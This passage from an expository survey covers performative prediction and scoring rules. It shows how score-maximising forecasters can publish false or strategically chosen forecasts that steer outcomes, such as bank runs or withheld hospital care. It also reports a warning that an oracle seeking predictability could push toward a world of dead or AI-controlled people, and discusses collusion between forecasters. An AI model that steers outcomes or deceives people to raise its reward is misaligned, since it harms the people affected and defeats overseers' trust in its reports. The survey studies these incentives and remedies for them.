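Other researchers have relaxed the early assumptions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version for slow reactions, in which the data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the current model. For example, borrowers may take years to learn what a lender rewards. Retraining still converges under similar conditions. Neural networks pose a different problem because their loss is not bowl-shaped in the parameters. One solution is to measure the model by its outputs instead, which leads to conditions that neural networks can meet much more easily. This is also more realistic, since applicants react to a lender's decisions and never see the model's parameters.

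Several predictors can also affect the same outcome, which makes it harder for their forecasts to settle. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies when predictors that all retrain at once reach an equilibrium in which each is the best for the data they jointly produce. For example, suppose two newspapers forecast runs at the same banks, and each extra point in either forecast adds 0.6 points to the actual chance. If only one newspaper retrains, the slope is 0.6 and its forecast settles. If both retrain together from the same starting forecast, the slope is 1.2 and their forecasts move away from the fixed point. Testing each newspaper's influence separately could therefore miss the instability. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that some systems of this kind become chaotic.

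A model's decisions often determine which outcomes its engineers see, although the theory usually assumes that they see a full sample of the world the model produced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, lists this filtering among the main kinds of feedback loop. A lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved, and a group it often rejects may gradually disappear from its training data. A retrained model can then look stable because the cases that would correct it are missing.

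Field evidence remains scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that each one produced. This would be expensive, slow and sometimes unethical. Most experiments take a fixed dataset, such as credit records, and add an invented rule for how people react. These experiments can confirm that an algorithm behaves as the theorems predict, but they show little about how large εβ/γ is for any real lender or newspaper.

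### Calibrated forecasts for any reaction

The convergence theorem does not cover cut-offs, because a small change in a prediction near a cut-off can make the outcome jump. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when small changes in the forecast have large effects. The 1954 existence proofs gave no efficient method and covered only outcomes that change continuously with the forecast. Perdomo's result requires that outcomes stay within known limits and that predictions affect the outcome but not the information the model starts from.

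The method builds on algorithms that stay calibrated even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. These algorithms use past errors to choose each new forecast so that the errors cannot build up. The public cannot be harder to predict than such an adversary, however it reacts to the forecasts. After n rounds of publishing forecasts and observing outcomes, the forecaster stops learning and makes each later prediction with one of the n earlier rules, picked at random. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as it would if the forecasts had no effect on outcomes.

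The random choice is essential. With the deposit guarantee, no single forecast is correct, but the newspaper could publish 49.9% for two-thirds of the banks and 50% for the rest. Runs would then hit 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 50% of all the banks. The forecasts would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who rounded them to the nearest percentage point, but anyone who checked the two groups separately would find both forecasts badly wrong. The regulators do treat 49.9% and 50% differently. Perdomo's result for such cases covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

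*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) addresses problems where a single stable model does not exist or is too hard to find. It proves that algorithms with low regret, which over time do almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, achieve performative stability.

Perdomo then shows that calibrated predictions can be nearly useless. In his example, the event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 50%, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is calibrated, but the event then has about a 50% chance of happening, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast can produce in this example. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and reduce the error to 0.01.

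Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to both steer outcomes and match them. The example supports this only if accuracy is the goal. A forecast of 100% also has an error of 0.01, but announcing it makes the event happen 99% of the time, and the event might be a bank run.

### Accurate forecasts and a failed common effort

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which seeking accurate forecasts usually leads to a bad outcome. It uses a collective-risk game, a simple model of problems such as containing an epidemic. Each player has some money and decides whether to contribute part of it to a common effort. If too few contribute, everyone risks losing what they have.

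Suppose ten players have $1 each and choose whether to pay 20 cents. If fewer than five pay, each player faces a 40% chance of losing everything. A selfish player therefore pays only if exactly four others will, because the payment removes the risk only in that case. A predictor announces who will pay, and the players fully believe it. After each round, the engineers retrain it to announce whatever the players just did.

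If the first forecast names five payers, each of them expects four others to pay and so pays. The remaining players expect five payments and keep their money. The forecast is correct, and the effort succeeds in every round. If the first forecast names four, those four expect only three others to pay and refuse, while each of the other six expects four payments and pays. The effort succeeds in that round. The next forecast names these six, so every player expects at least five others to pay, and nobody does. From then on, the predictor correctly forecasts that nobody will pay. After any other first forecast, nobody pays in any round.

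Therefore, only one of the eleven numbers of payers the predictor could name leads to lasting success. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that if everyone plays in one group and more than one payer is needed, retraining settles within two steps, and the chance that nobody pays approaches 100% as the group grows. They describe this as minimizing welfare. A group is even worse off if a few people pay and it still fails, but the worst outcome that can last is that nobody pays. In the ten-player game, players end up with an average of 60 cents each when nobody pays, compared with 90 cents when five pay. The predictor is perfectly accurate in both cases.

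This result is unusually stark because the players trust the predictor completely and are perfectly selfish. Góis and colleagues also simulated networks of 20 players whose trust in the predictor rose and fell with its past accuracy. A neural network trained for accuracy still produced very little cooperation unless only a small share of players had to pay for the group to succeed. One trained to make groups succeed did much better, but its forecasts were less accurate. It still had to stay somewhat accurate, because players stop following a predictor they no longer trust. Its training also used the players' exact decision rule, which no forecaster of a real epidemic would have.

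The philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two views of what a forecaster should do in such cases. On the mitigation view, the forecaster should allow for people's reactions and aim for predictions that remain accurate. On the appraisal view, people should judge a model partly by its effects, such as deaths that a frightening epidemic forecast prevented. According to Fybish and Susnjak, Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, since mitigation may give up real benefits and appraisal may let the modeller's values undermine the model's credibility. Mitigation has a further problem in the collective-risk game, where the forecaster could accurately predict either paying or refusing and so cannot choose between the two predictions on accuracy alone.

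## Why scoring forecasts for accuracy can reward steering

A forecaster that knew how people would react could compare what would happen after each possible forecast and publish the one with the highest expected score, which retraining does not do. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a forecaster will usually publish a false forecast, even if the scoring rule is proper and a true forecast exists.

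The guarantee of honesty has never covered forecasters who can influence the event they are forecasting. In a 1956 paper on scoring rules, the computer scientist John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

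### Predictable outcomes earn higher scores

An honest forecaster who gives an event probability q expects a quadratic score of q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.50 when q is 50%, 0.52 at 40% or 60%, 0.82 at 10% or 90%, and 1 when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster in a desert will therefore outscore an equally good one on a showery coast, but this does no harm because neither can change the weather.

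A forecaster that can't influence the outcome can raise its expected score only by reducing the error in its report. If it can influence the outcome, it can also raise its score by making the outcome more predictable (reducing its variance), and it may do so even when this increases the error in its report.

Under every strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is higher at some true probabilities than at others. For a fixed report, the expected score is the average of the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities, so each report's expected score plots as a straight line against the true probability. The honest report has the highest line at the true probability, so an honest forecaster's expected score follows the upper edge of these lines. This edge, which Oesterheld and colleagues call G, is convex, meaning it curves upward, and its highest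 point is at a probability of 0 or 1.

Changing the scoring rule cannot remove the bend without also removing the incentive for honesty. If G were straight, all the lines would coincide, and a forecaster would expect the same score for any report, honest or not.

The scoring rule determines which outcomes score best. The quadratic and logarithmic scores treat an event and its absence alike, so they reward certainty that the event will happen as much as certainty that it won't. But a rule that scores a forecast of p as 2p − p² if the event happens and −p² if it does not is also strictly proper, and an honest forecaster who gives the event probability q expects a score of q². Under this rule, a forecaster gains by making the event more likely, whatever the event is.

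### A false forecast that beats the true one

Suppose a newspaper publishes forecasts for a bank with calmer depositors than before, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of a run f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0% leads to a 20% chance of a run, and every two points added to the forecast raise that chance by one point. The only correct forecast is 40%, which leads to a 40% chance of a run.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Score an honest forecast of that chance would earn | Penalty for the error | Expected score |
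|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The expected score is 0.60 − 0.2p, so the forecaster scores highest on average by reporting 0%. That report is false, because the chance is 20% once it is made. It also steers the outcome, because the honest forecast would have left the chance at 40%.

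Steering halves the risk of a run here, but only because the correct forecast was below 50%. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the only correct forecast is 60%, and the highest-scoring report is 100%. Reporting 100% raises the chance of a run to 80% and again scores 0.60, while the correct forecast scores 0.52.

At the first bank, even a tiny misreport raises the predictor's expected score. Lowering the forecast from 40% to 39% lowers the actual chance to 39.5%. The half-point error lowers the score by 0.00005, but the more predictable outcome raises it by 0.00205. For small misreports, the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain is roughly proportional to the change in the actual chance.

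### How often the best report is false

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that probability as its only fixed point, yet a different report scores higher.

The proof starts with the case where people trust forecasts so completely that the actual probability always matches the forecast. Because G is convex, some other forecast then scores higher than the chosen one. Now suppose people trust forecasts slightly less, so that for any forecast other than the chosen one, the actual probability lies slightly closer to the chosen value than the forecast does. Only the chosen forecast is now exactly true, but the other forecast still scores higher because its small error lowers its score very little.

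These cases are also typical. A report strictly between 0 and 1 can be both true and optimal only if f or G is flat at that point. For the quadratic score, G is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a smooth reaction function drawn at random, from a distribution that does not favour any exact value or slope, has zero probability of allowing such a report.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows which way forecasters misreport in two simple models. In the first, the event's probability moves toward the forecast, and forecasters exaggerate, overstating probabilities above 50% and understating those below it. In the second, confident forecasts pull the probability back toward 50%, as when a predicted landslide keeps the favourite's voters at home. Forecasters then understate their confidence, because a bold forecast would make the result harder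 to predict.

All these results concern a forecaster that knows the reaction function and maximizes its expected score. Whether training produces such a forecaster depends on the training procedure.

### How large the errors can be

When f and G are smooth, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the best report p. For a single probability, it is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

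Here f′ is the slope of the reaction function, G′ is the slope of the honest score and G″ is its curvature. A steep f gives the forecaster more influence, and a steep G gives it more to gain from using it. A sharply curved G penalizes errors more heavily. For the quadratic score, the error is at most the slope of f times the report's distance from 50%, so it can never exceed half the slope of f. For the logarithmic score, it can never exceed about 0.22 times that slope.

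The next table applies the quadratic score to banks whose only correct forecast is 40% but whose depositors react with different strength.

| Slope of f | Best report | Actual chance of a run | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36.7% | 39.3% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 37.8% | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 32% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 8% | 8 |

The error shrinks again at high slopes because the report cannot go below 0% and the outcome follows the report more closely. The forecaster at the last bank is more accurate than the one at the bank above it, even though it moved the outcome much further from 40%. So a small error is poor evidence that a forecaster is not steering.

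Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions, and their program found the best report under the quadratic score for 948 of them within its time limit. The average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.10, roughly what results from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The median distance was 0.076, and more than a quarter of the reports were off by over 0.10.

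These figures are a poor guide to how wrong real forecasts would be. In the simulation, announcing one outcome with certainty could lead to any set of probabilities, which is probably far more influence than most published forecasts have. At a slope of 0.05, the error for a two-outcome forecast under the quadratic score could not exceed 2.5 points.

### Changing the scoring rule

With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, in which G grows in proportion to e^(Kp). The slope of G divided by its curvature is 1/K everywhere, so a large K keeps the error small. With K = 50, the forecaster at the first calm bank would announce 42%, and the actual chance would be 41%.

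Such a rule is hard to use because the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with the forecast. With K = 50, the penalty for a small misreport is about 4,000 times as large near 67% as near 50%. A person would have little reason to be careful about forecasts near 50%, and a model trained with the rule might learn to make them badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee has this problem, and that it worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

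The exponential rule also rewards steering. Because its G always rises, it gives the highest expected score at the highest fixed point. In the bank example with three correct forecasts, that is a 90% chance of a run. The mirror image of the rule would favour 10%, so the choice of rule determines which direction of steering is rewarded.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given strength. When influence is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence does. In an election with three candidates, G is a surface over all the possible forecasts, with contour lines like a hill's. A forecaster loses little score by shifting its report a short way along a contour. If this sideways shift pushes the real probabilities uphill, the false report earns a higher expected score than an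 accurate one. With two outcomes, all the forecasts lie on a single line, so there is no sideways direction.

Audits are another option. Chan adds an expected fine that grows with the distance between the forecast and the event's probability before the forecast. For the bank with a slope of 0.4, where the best report is 20%, a fine that grows as fast as the score's own penalty for error would move the report to about 37%. Larger fines would bring it closer to the original probability of 40%, but it never reaches 40% under a strictly proper rule. Replacing the score with a fixed salary and keeping the fine does produce honest reports, because the forecaster then gains nothing from a predictable outcome. However, the auditor needs to know the true probability, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

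Boeken and colleagues, who also study forecasts made for each possible action, propose scoring the error without the variance. Suppose a newspaper publishes the same forecast p for n similar banks, and a share s of them suffer runs. The penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term subtracts the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. On average, the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the actual probability. At the first calm bank, the average penalty would be zero for a forecast of 40% and 0.04 for a forecast of 0%. If a true forecast exists, the best forecast is therefore always a true one. But this method needs at least two outcomes produced by the same forecast, so it cannot score a forecast about a single event. It also gives every true forecast the same score, so it does not determine which one the forecaster will choose.

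### When only one forecast is correct

If an oracle always reported fixed points, developers could avoid harmful steering by consulting it only where a single correct forecast exists and its effects are mild. But an oracle that maximizes its score may report a different forecast because it scores higher.

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of a run after any forecast up to 20%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.97 points to the chance. The only correct forecast is 20%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.68. A forecast of 100% makes a run 97.6% likely, so it is off by only 2.4 points and has an expected score of 0.95. The forecaster therefore scores best by causing a run that the honest forecast would probably have avoided. Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the highest-scoring forecast can be almost anywhere on the scale, however far it is from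 the only correct one.

This bank's depositors are extraordinarily trusting of the forecast. If each further point in the forecast added less than 0.8 points to the chance of a run, the honest forecast would score higher than a forecast of 100%. A single forecast is fairly safe when its influence is weak. If the slope of f never exceeds 0.1, the report that maximizes the quadratic score moves the actual probability by at most about half a point from what it would be under an honest forecast.

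An oracle that makes many forecasts could have a larger effect. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, distinguish an oracle that considers each answer separately from one that also considers how an answer will affect its later predictions. The second kind could accept a poor score on one question to make many others easier to predict. They warn that pushing the world toward predictability can be very dangerous even if it never reaches a fixed point, because the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under an AI's control. The convexity argument supports their claim that the incentive favors predictability, but such an outcome would also require a system with vast influence and the ability to plan how to use it, which the theorems do not cover.

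### True reports chosen for their effects

A forecaster that never lies can still steer if more than one forecast would be accurate once published. At the bank, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct, with expected quadratic scores of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. A forecaster choosing among them by score would reject 60% and have no preference between the other two. If the highest correct forecast were 95% instead of 90%, its expected score would be 0.905, and the forecaster would choose it, making a bank run more likely than either of the other forecasts would.

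If the forecaster isn't limited to true reports, it already prefers runs at the original bank. Announcing 0% leads to an 8.1% chance of a run and a score of 0.838, while announcing 100% leads to a 94.6% chance and a score of 0.892, the highest available. Predicting a run scores higher because depositors react more strongly to changes in the forecast near 90% than near 10%. The result is similar under the logarithmic score, which penalizes false certainty without limit. The best report is then about 97%, and the actual chance of a run is about 94%.

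Comparing the forecasts with how often runs occur would expose these false reports, but not a true report chosen for its effects.

A predictor's accuracy can reflect the effects of its predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI repeatedly predicted whether human participants would take one box or two. One version always predicted one box, and the other always predicted two. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour shifted, not because the AI changed how it predicted. The increase came from the version that always predicted two boxes, while the other version's accuracy stayed about the same. Neither version chose its predictions for their effects, but anyone selecting between them on accuracy would have come to favour the one whose predictions changed people's behaviour.

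When several forecasts would come true, developers could ask an oracle to choose the one best for people. But Hudson and Treutlein point out that developers would then have to give the oracle the right goals, and avoiding that problem was part of the reason for using an oracle.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, proposes removing the oracle's choice by having it report a set of probabilities. People might act on all or part of the set, and each part would lead to some actual probability of the event. The oracle reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists and that it contains only one probability when the report doesn't affect the event.

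In a simpler version, the oracle reports a range. Under a mild assumption about how people react, one end of the range is the probability with no forecast, and the other is the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach starting from that probability. If the bank with three fixed points had a 30% chance of a run with no forecast, the oracle would report 10% to 30%. If it had a 70% chance, the oracle would report 70% to 90%.

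The range of 10% to 30% leaves out the 90% forecast, which would also come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every fixed point, but for this bank its range would have to run from 10% to 90%, which would give depositors very little information. The oracle would also have to predict how people react to sets of probabilities. Developers could not easily train the oracle to report these sets honestly, because proper scoring rules work poorly for them.

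## Predictions used to choose between actions

Forecasts affect outcomes mainly through people's responses, so a natural remedy for steering is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. A hospital can ask how likely a patient is to die with extra care and how likely without it, then choose the better option. Each prediction is conditional on a particular response, so announcing it cannot change the probability it describes.

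The predictions can still change which response the hospital chooses, and the hospital sees only the outcome of that response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from an intensive care unit. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. Whether a patient will die is easier to predict when the chance is 90% than when it is 20%, so a forecaster scored for accuracy does better if the hospital withholds the extra care. The forecaster can cause this by reporting the true 90% for ordinary care and an even higher figure for extra care. The hospital then gives ordinary care, 90% of the patients die, and the only forecast the hospital can check is accurate.

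Conditional predictions have not helped these patients. If the hospital had instead asked for a single forecast and given extra care whenever it was above 70%, the highest-scoring forecast would have been exactly 70%. The patients would still have received ordinary care and 90% of them would have died, but the hospital could at least have seen that the forecast was wrong.

### An impossibility result for a single forecaster

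Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In one of their examples, which Hudson retells, action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. The decision-maker wants success and takes whichever action has the higher forecast. The forecaster knows both probabilities and receives the logarithmic score for the action taken.

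If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If the forecaster reports 20% for action 1 and the true 25% for action 2, the decision-maker takes action 2, and the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. The false report improves the forecaster's expected score but halves the chance of success. Because nobody tries action 1, the false 20% is never tested. Over many such decisions the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated, because the decision-maker would take only the actions forecast at 25%, and a quarter of those would succeed.

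Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can give a single forecaster reason to reveal the best action in every case. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, as the logarithmic and quadratic scores do.

When there are only two outcomes, success and failure, an honest forecaster scored by a symmetric rule expects the same score for an action with a 25% chance of success as for one with a 75% chance. It expects a lower score for an action with a 50% chance, because the outcome is harder to predict. The forecaster therefore prefers the 25% action to the 50% one, while the decision-maker prefers the 50% one.

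Relaxing any of the three conditions can avoid the problem. The decision-maker can sometimes act at random, the forecaster's reward can depend on how good the outcome is, or several forecasters can compete.

### Taking every action some of the time

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In these markets, experts bet on the outcome of each possible action, and the organiser then takes one action and cancels the bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who uses such a market to decide which of two developers to hire. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the market about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

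The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert has not improved, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast. Here the expert steers the manager toward the option whose forecast the expert can improve, whether or not that option is the most predictable.

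Chen and colleagues solve the problem by giving every action some chance and dividing the score by the probability of the action taken. If action 2 has a 1% chance, its forecast counts only one time in a hundred, but it then counts a hundred times as much. On average the two effects cancel:

Σ dₐ × (1/dₐ) × (expected score for action a) = Σ (expected score for action a),

where dₐ is the probability of taking action a, and the sums cover all the actions. The forecaster expects the sum of the ordinary scores for every action, whatever the probabilities are, so it gains nothing by changing them.

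They also prove that no scheme can strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being chosen. If the decision-maker never takes an action, the forecaster's beliefs about that action don't affect the payment it expects from any report. The chance can be small, but as it shrinks, the payments grow and the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit.

Chen and colleagues concede that managers would not credibly commit to this, because they prefer to hire the faster developer. The hospital would have to withhold extra care from some patients at random, even after a forecast that the care would save most of them. Hudson adds a difficulty specific to machine learning. A model learns about a rare action only when someone takes it, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen would supply about one training example per million decisions.

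### Paying for good outcomes

A decision-maker who always wants the best action can instead give up symmetry and pay more when things go well. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies contracts that give each expert a fixed share of the client's profit. Each expert then earns most by recommending the most profitable project. When the client cannot see what the experts' research costs, giving each of n experts a share of 1/(n + 1) minimises the client's worst-case loss compared with an ideal arrangement. A single expert would receive half the profit. The share is that large to pay for research, since any positive share is enough to make the best recommendation the most rewarding.

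A fixed share does not reward the expert for saying how well the project is likely to go. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that a client can learn this too by selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Each share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and an expert who reports a probability p receives 2p shares for a total of p². The last of these shares is priced at p, so the expert does best to buy until the price reaches its real estimate, which means reporting that estimate. If the true chance of success is q, an expert who reports q expects to earn q². In Othman and Sandholm's example that is 0.25 for action 1 and 0.0625 for action 2, so the expert does best by recommending action 1 and reporting 50%.

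This is the asymmetric rule that would reward a forecaster in the bank example for making a run more likely. Here that incentive is useful because the decision-maker wants the event to happen.

With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such schemes can strictly reward the forecaster only for the recommendation and its expected value to the client, not for saying how risky the project is or how likely a particular outcome is. Any extra reward for accurate detail would make predictable projects more attractive to the forecaster. For example, suppose the best project has four equally likely outcomes and a bad one has one certain outcome. An honest forecaster would earn a quadratic score of 0.25 for the best project and 1 for the bad one. With several experts, the client also has to prevent anyone from profiting when the project fails, which rules out betting against it.

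The client can get the missing detail by dividing the work between two experts. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first expert knows the best action, recommends it, and receives a share of the results. The second expert forecasts the outcomes of that action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The second expert cannot gain by trying to steer the client's choice, because the client follows the first expert's recommendation regardless of the forecast.

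All these payments depend on somebody judging how good the outcome was. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify everything they value, and that an outcome can change what they value or their ability to report it. An AI system paid according to a person's stated satisfaction might gain by deceiving or pressuring that person. But the person has to judge only the outcome that occurred, while choosing among conditional forecasts requires comparing lists of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which people may do badly. Paying for results is therefore more attractive when the result is easy to judge and hard to fake, as when a developer must finish by a set date.

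### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and adds at least one more forecaster. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ s(pⱼ, o).

Here n is the number of forecasters, o is the outcome, pᵢ is forecaster i's prediction for the action taken, and s is an ordinary strictly proper, symmetric score. The sum covers every forecaster j other than i. With two forecasters, each one receives its own value of s minus its rival's. The scores they receive always add up to zero, so Hudson calls the competition zero-sum.

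If the decision-maker switches to an action whose outcome is easier to predict, every honest forecaster's ordinary score rises by the same amount. Each forecaster is scored relative to the others, so this gain cancels out. Forecasters also gain nothing by making outcomes less predictable. They can still gain by predicting the outcome of the chosen action more accurately than the others do.

The table applies each scheme to Othman and Sandholm's example. The false report puts action 1 at 20% and action 2 at the true 25%. In the second row the scores are divided by the probabilities of the actions, and in the last row an honest rival puts action 1 at 50%.

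| Scheme | Expected score, honest report | Expected score, false report |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score for the action taken | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| Random choice, as in Chen and colleagues | −1.255 | −1.479 |
| Payment of 1 for a success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score minus the rival's | 0 | −0.223 |

The last row depends on how the decision-maker handles disagreement. In Hudson's main result, the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Because the honest rival forecasts 50% for action 1, the decision-maker still takes that action, and the dishonest forecaster loses points for its error.

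The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and shows that no harmful set of lies is an equilibrium, meaning a set of forecasts in which no forecaster could gain by changing only its own. With two forecasters, each can guarantee itself a score of 0 by copying the other, so both expect exactly 0 in equilibrium. If both understate action 1 at 20%, the decision-maker takes action 2. Either forecaster can then report the true 50% for action 1, so that the decision-maker takes action 1 and that forecaster expects to win by 0.223. If both overstate action 2 at 60%, either can report the true 25% instead. The other's 60% still makes the decision-maker take action 2, and the honest forecaster expects to win by about 0.253. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasters report its probabilities truthfully.

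The forecasters have no reason to lie about the other actions, but their predictions about them may not be exactly honest. Competition limits the errors. If a forecaster put action 2 at 1%, a rival could announce 51%, cause the decision-maker to take action 2, and still score better.

Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. If a symmetric score gives these guarantees for every consistent set of preferences a decision-maker might have, it must have the zero-sum form, apart from an optional term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional predictions are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem does not rule out paying forecasters for good outcomes, because those payments are not symmetric.

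### The experiment with eight actions

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probability of each outcome under each action. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences read the forecasts and chose an action at random, with a higher probability of choosing actions that looked better. Hudson deliberately allowed steering by having the training procedure adjust the forecasting model in whatever direction improved the model's expected score, even if the improvement came from changing the decision-maker's choice.

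Hudson trained one model on its own score and, for comparison, used two versions of the zero-sum score. The first version scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The second used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model and score them against each other.

The model trained on its own score became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply. When it fell, the decision-maker's utility, which measures how well the decisions satisfied its preferences, stopped rising. With each of the two zero-sum scores, accuracy improved on both measures, and utility kept rising to a higher level.

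Steering reinforced itself during training. When the model was bad at forecasting an action's outcome, it scored better by discouraging the decision-maker from taking that action. Training then discouraged any improvement in the forecast that would have made the action more attractive.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of removing this behavior. One stopped training from counting the forecast's effect on the decision, much as if the model were learning only from historical data. Competition with a frozen copy worked about as well as this simpler method, because the two adjust the model in nearly the same way. The dropout version reduced steering faster and led to higher accuracy and utility, though its advantage was statistically significant only over the simpler method, not over the frozen copy.

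The first experiment therefore does not show that developers need competition, since they could have directly removed the reward for steering. The second gives some evidence that competition between slightly different forecasts works better. Hudson obtained similar results with the quadratic score, with more than two forecasts, and with a decision-maker who averaged the forecasts. But all of these experiments used an artificial world with eight actions, and Hudson notes that tests with more complex, real data are still needed.

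### Unequal information, collusion and missing actions

Hudson's theorem assumes that every forecaster has the same information. Suppose one forecaster knows that developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and developer B a 75% chance. Its rival agrees about B but gives A only a 50% chance. If both are honest, the manager hires B, and both score 0. If the better-informed forecaster instead reports 76% for A, the manager hires A, who is less likely to finish on time. The forecaster's report is off by six points and its rival's by twenty, so it expects to win by about 0.07 under the quadratic score. As in the decision market, it has steered the choice toward the option it knows more about.

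A rival that knew nothing and always reported 50% would have the same expected score for every action, so subtracting its score would leave the original incentive to steer unchanged. Using two copies of one model makes their information nearly equal. Each copy has reason to be honest if it treats the other's answer as fixed, but if it expects the other to reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that both will score 0 whatever they say and that it has no reason to be honest.

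A related risk is that two forecasters could collude to promote an action they both prefer for some other reason. Their scores always sum to zero, so lying together cannot raise their combined score, but telling the same lie does not lower either score. Training works against such an agreement because each forecaster could raise its own score by breaking it. This protection is weaker after training stops.

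Too little cooperation can also cause trouble if the decision-maker averages many forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters all wrongly put action 1 at 5% and correctly put action 2 at 25%. If one switched to 100% and 0%, the averages would be only 14.5% and 22.5%, and the decision-maker would still take action 2. No forecaster could therefore profit by correcting the error on its own. Hudson shows that averaging works with two forecasters if the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With any number of forecasters, the decision-maker can instead pick one at random and follow its advice.

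The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The diner has not yet chosen a meal, so a forecast that they will not enjoy a restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there. Listing every dish at every restaurant would remove this influence but make the list very long. Hudson proves that the diner can search it efficiently by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking how the meal would turn out if they continued with each half. Ten comparisons are enough for about a thousand dishes. A capable forecaster could shorten the search by first predicting which dish the diner will finally choose, so that the diner only needs to compare that dish with the rest of the list.

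A list of actions would work less well for the newspaper's bank forecast, because the reaction consists of thousands of separate decisions by depositors, and the newspaper controls none of them. Conditional predictions can remove a forecast's influence only when the person asking controls the response or can at least describe it in advance.

### Using these scores in training

Researchers have so far tried strictly proper scores for decisions mainly in simulations. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used them to train agents. In a contextual bandit problem, an agent sees some information about the situation, chooses an action, and learns the result of that action only. Random choices harm no one in a simulation, so the approach of Chen and colleagues is easier to use there than in a hospital.

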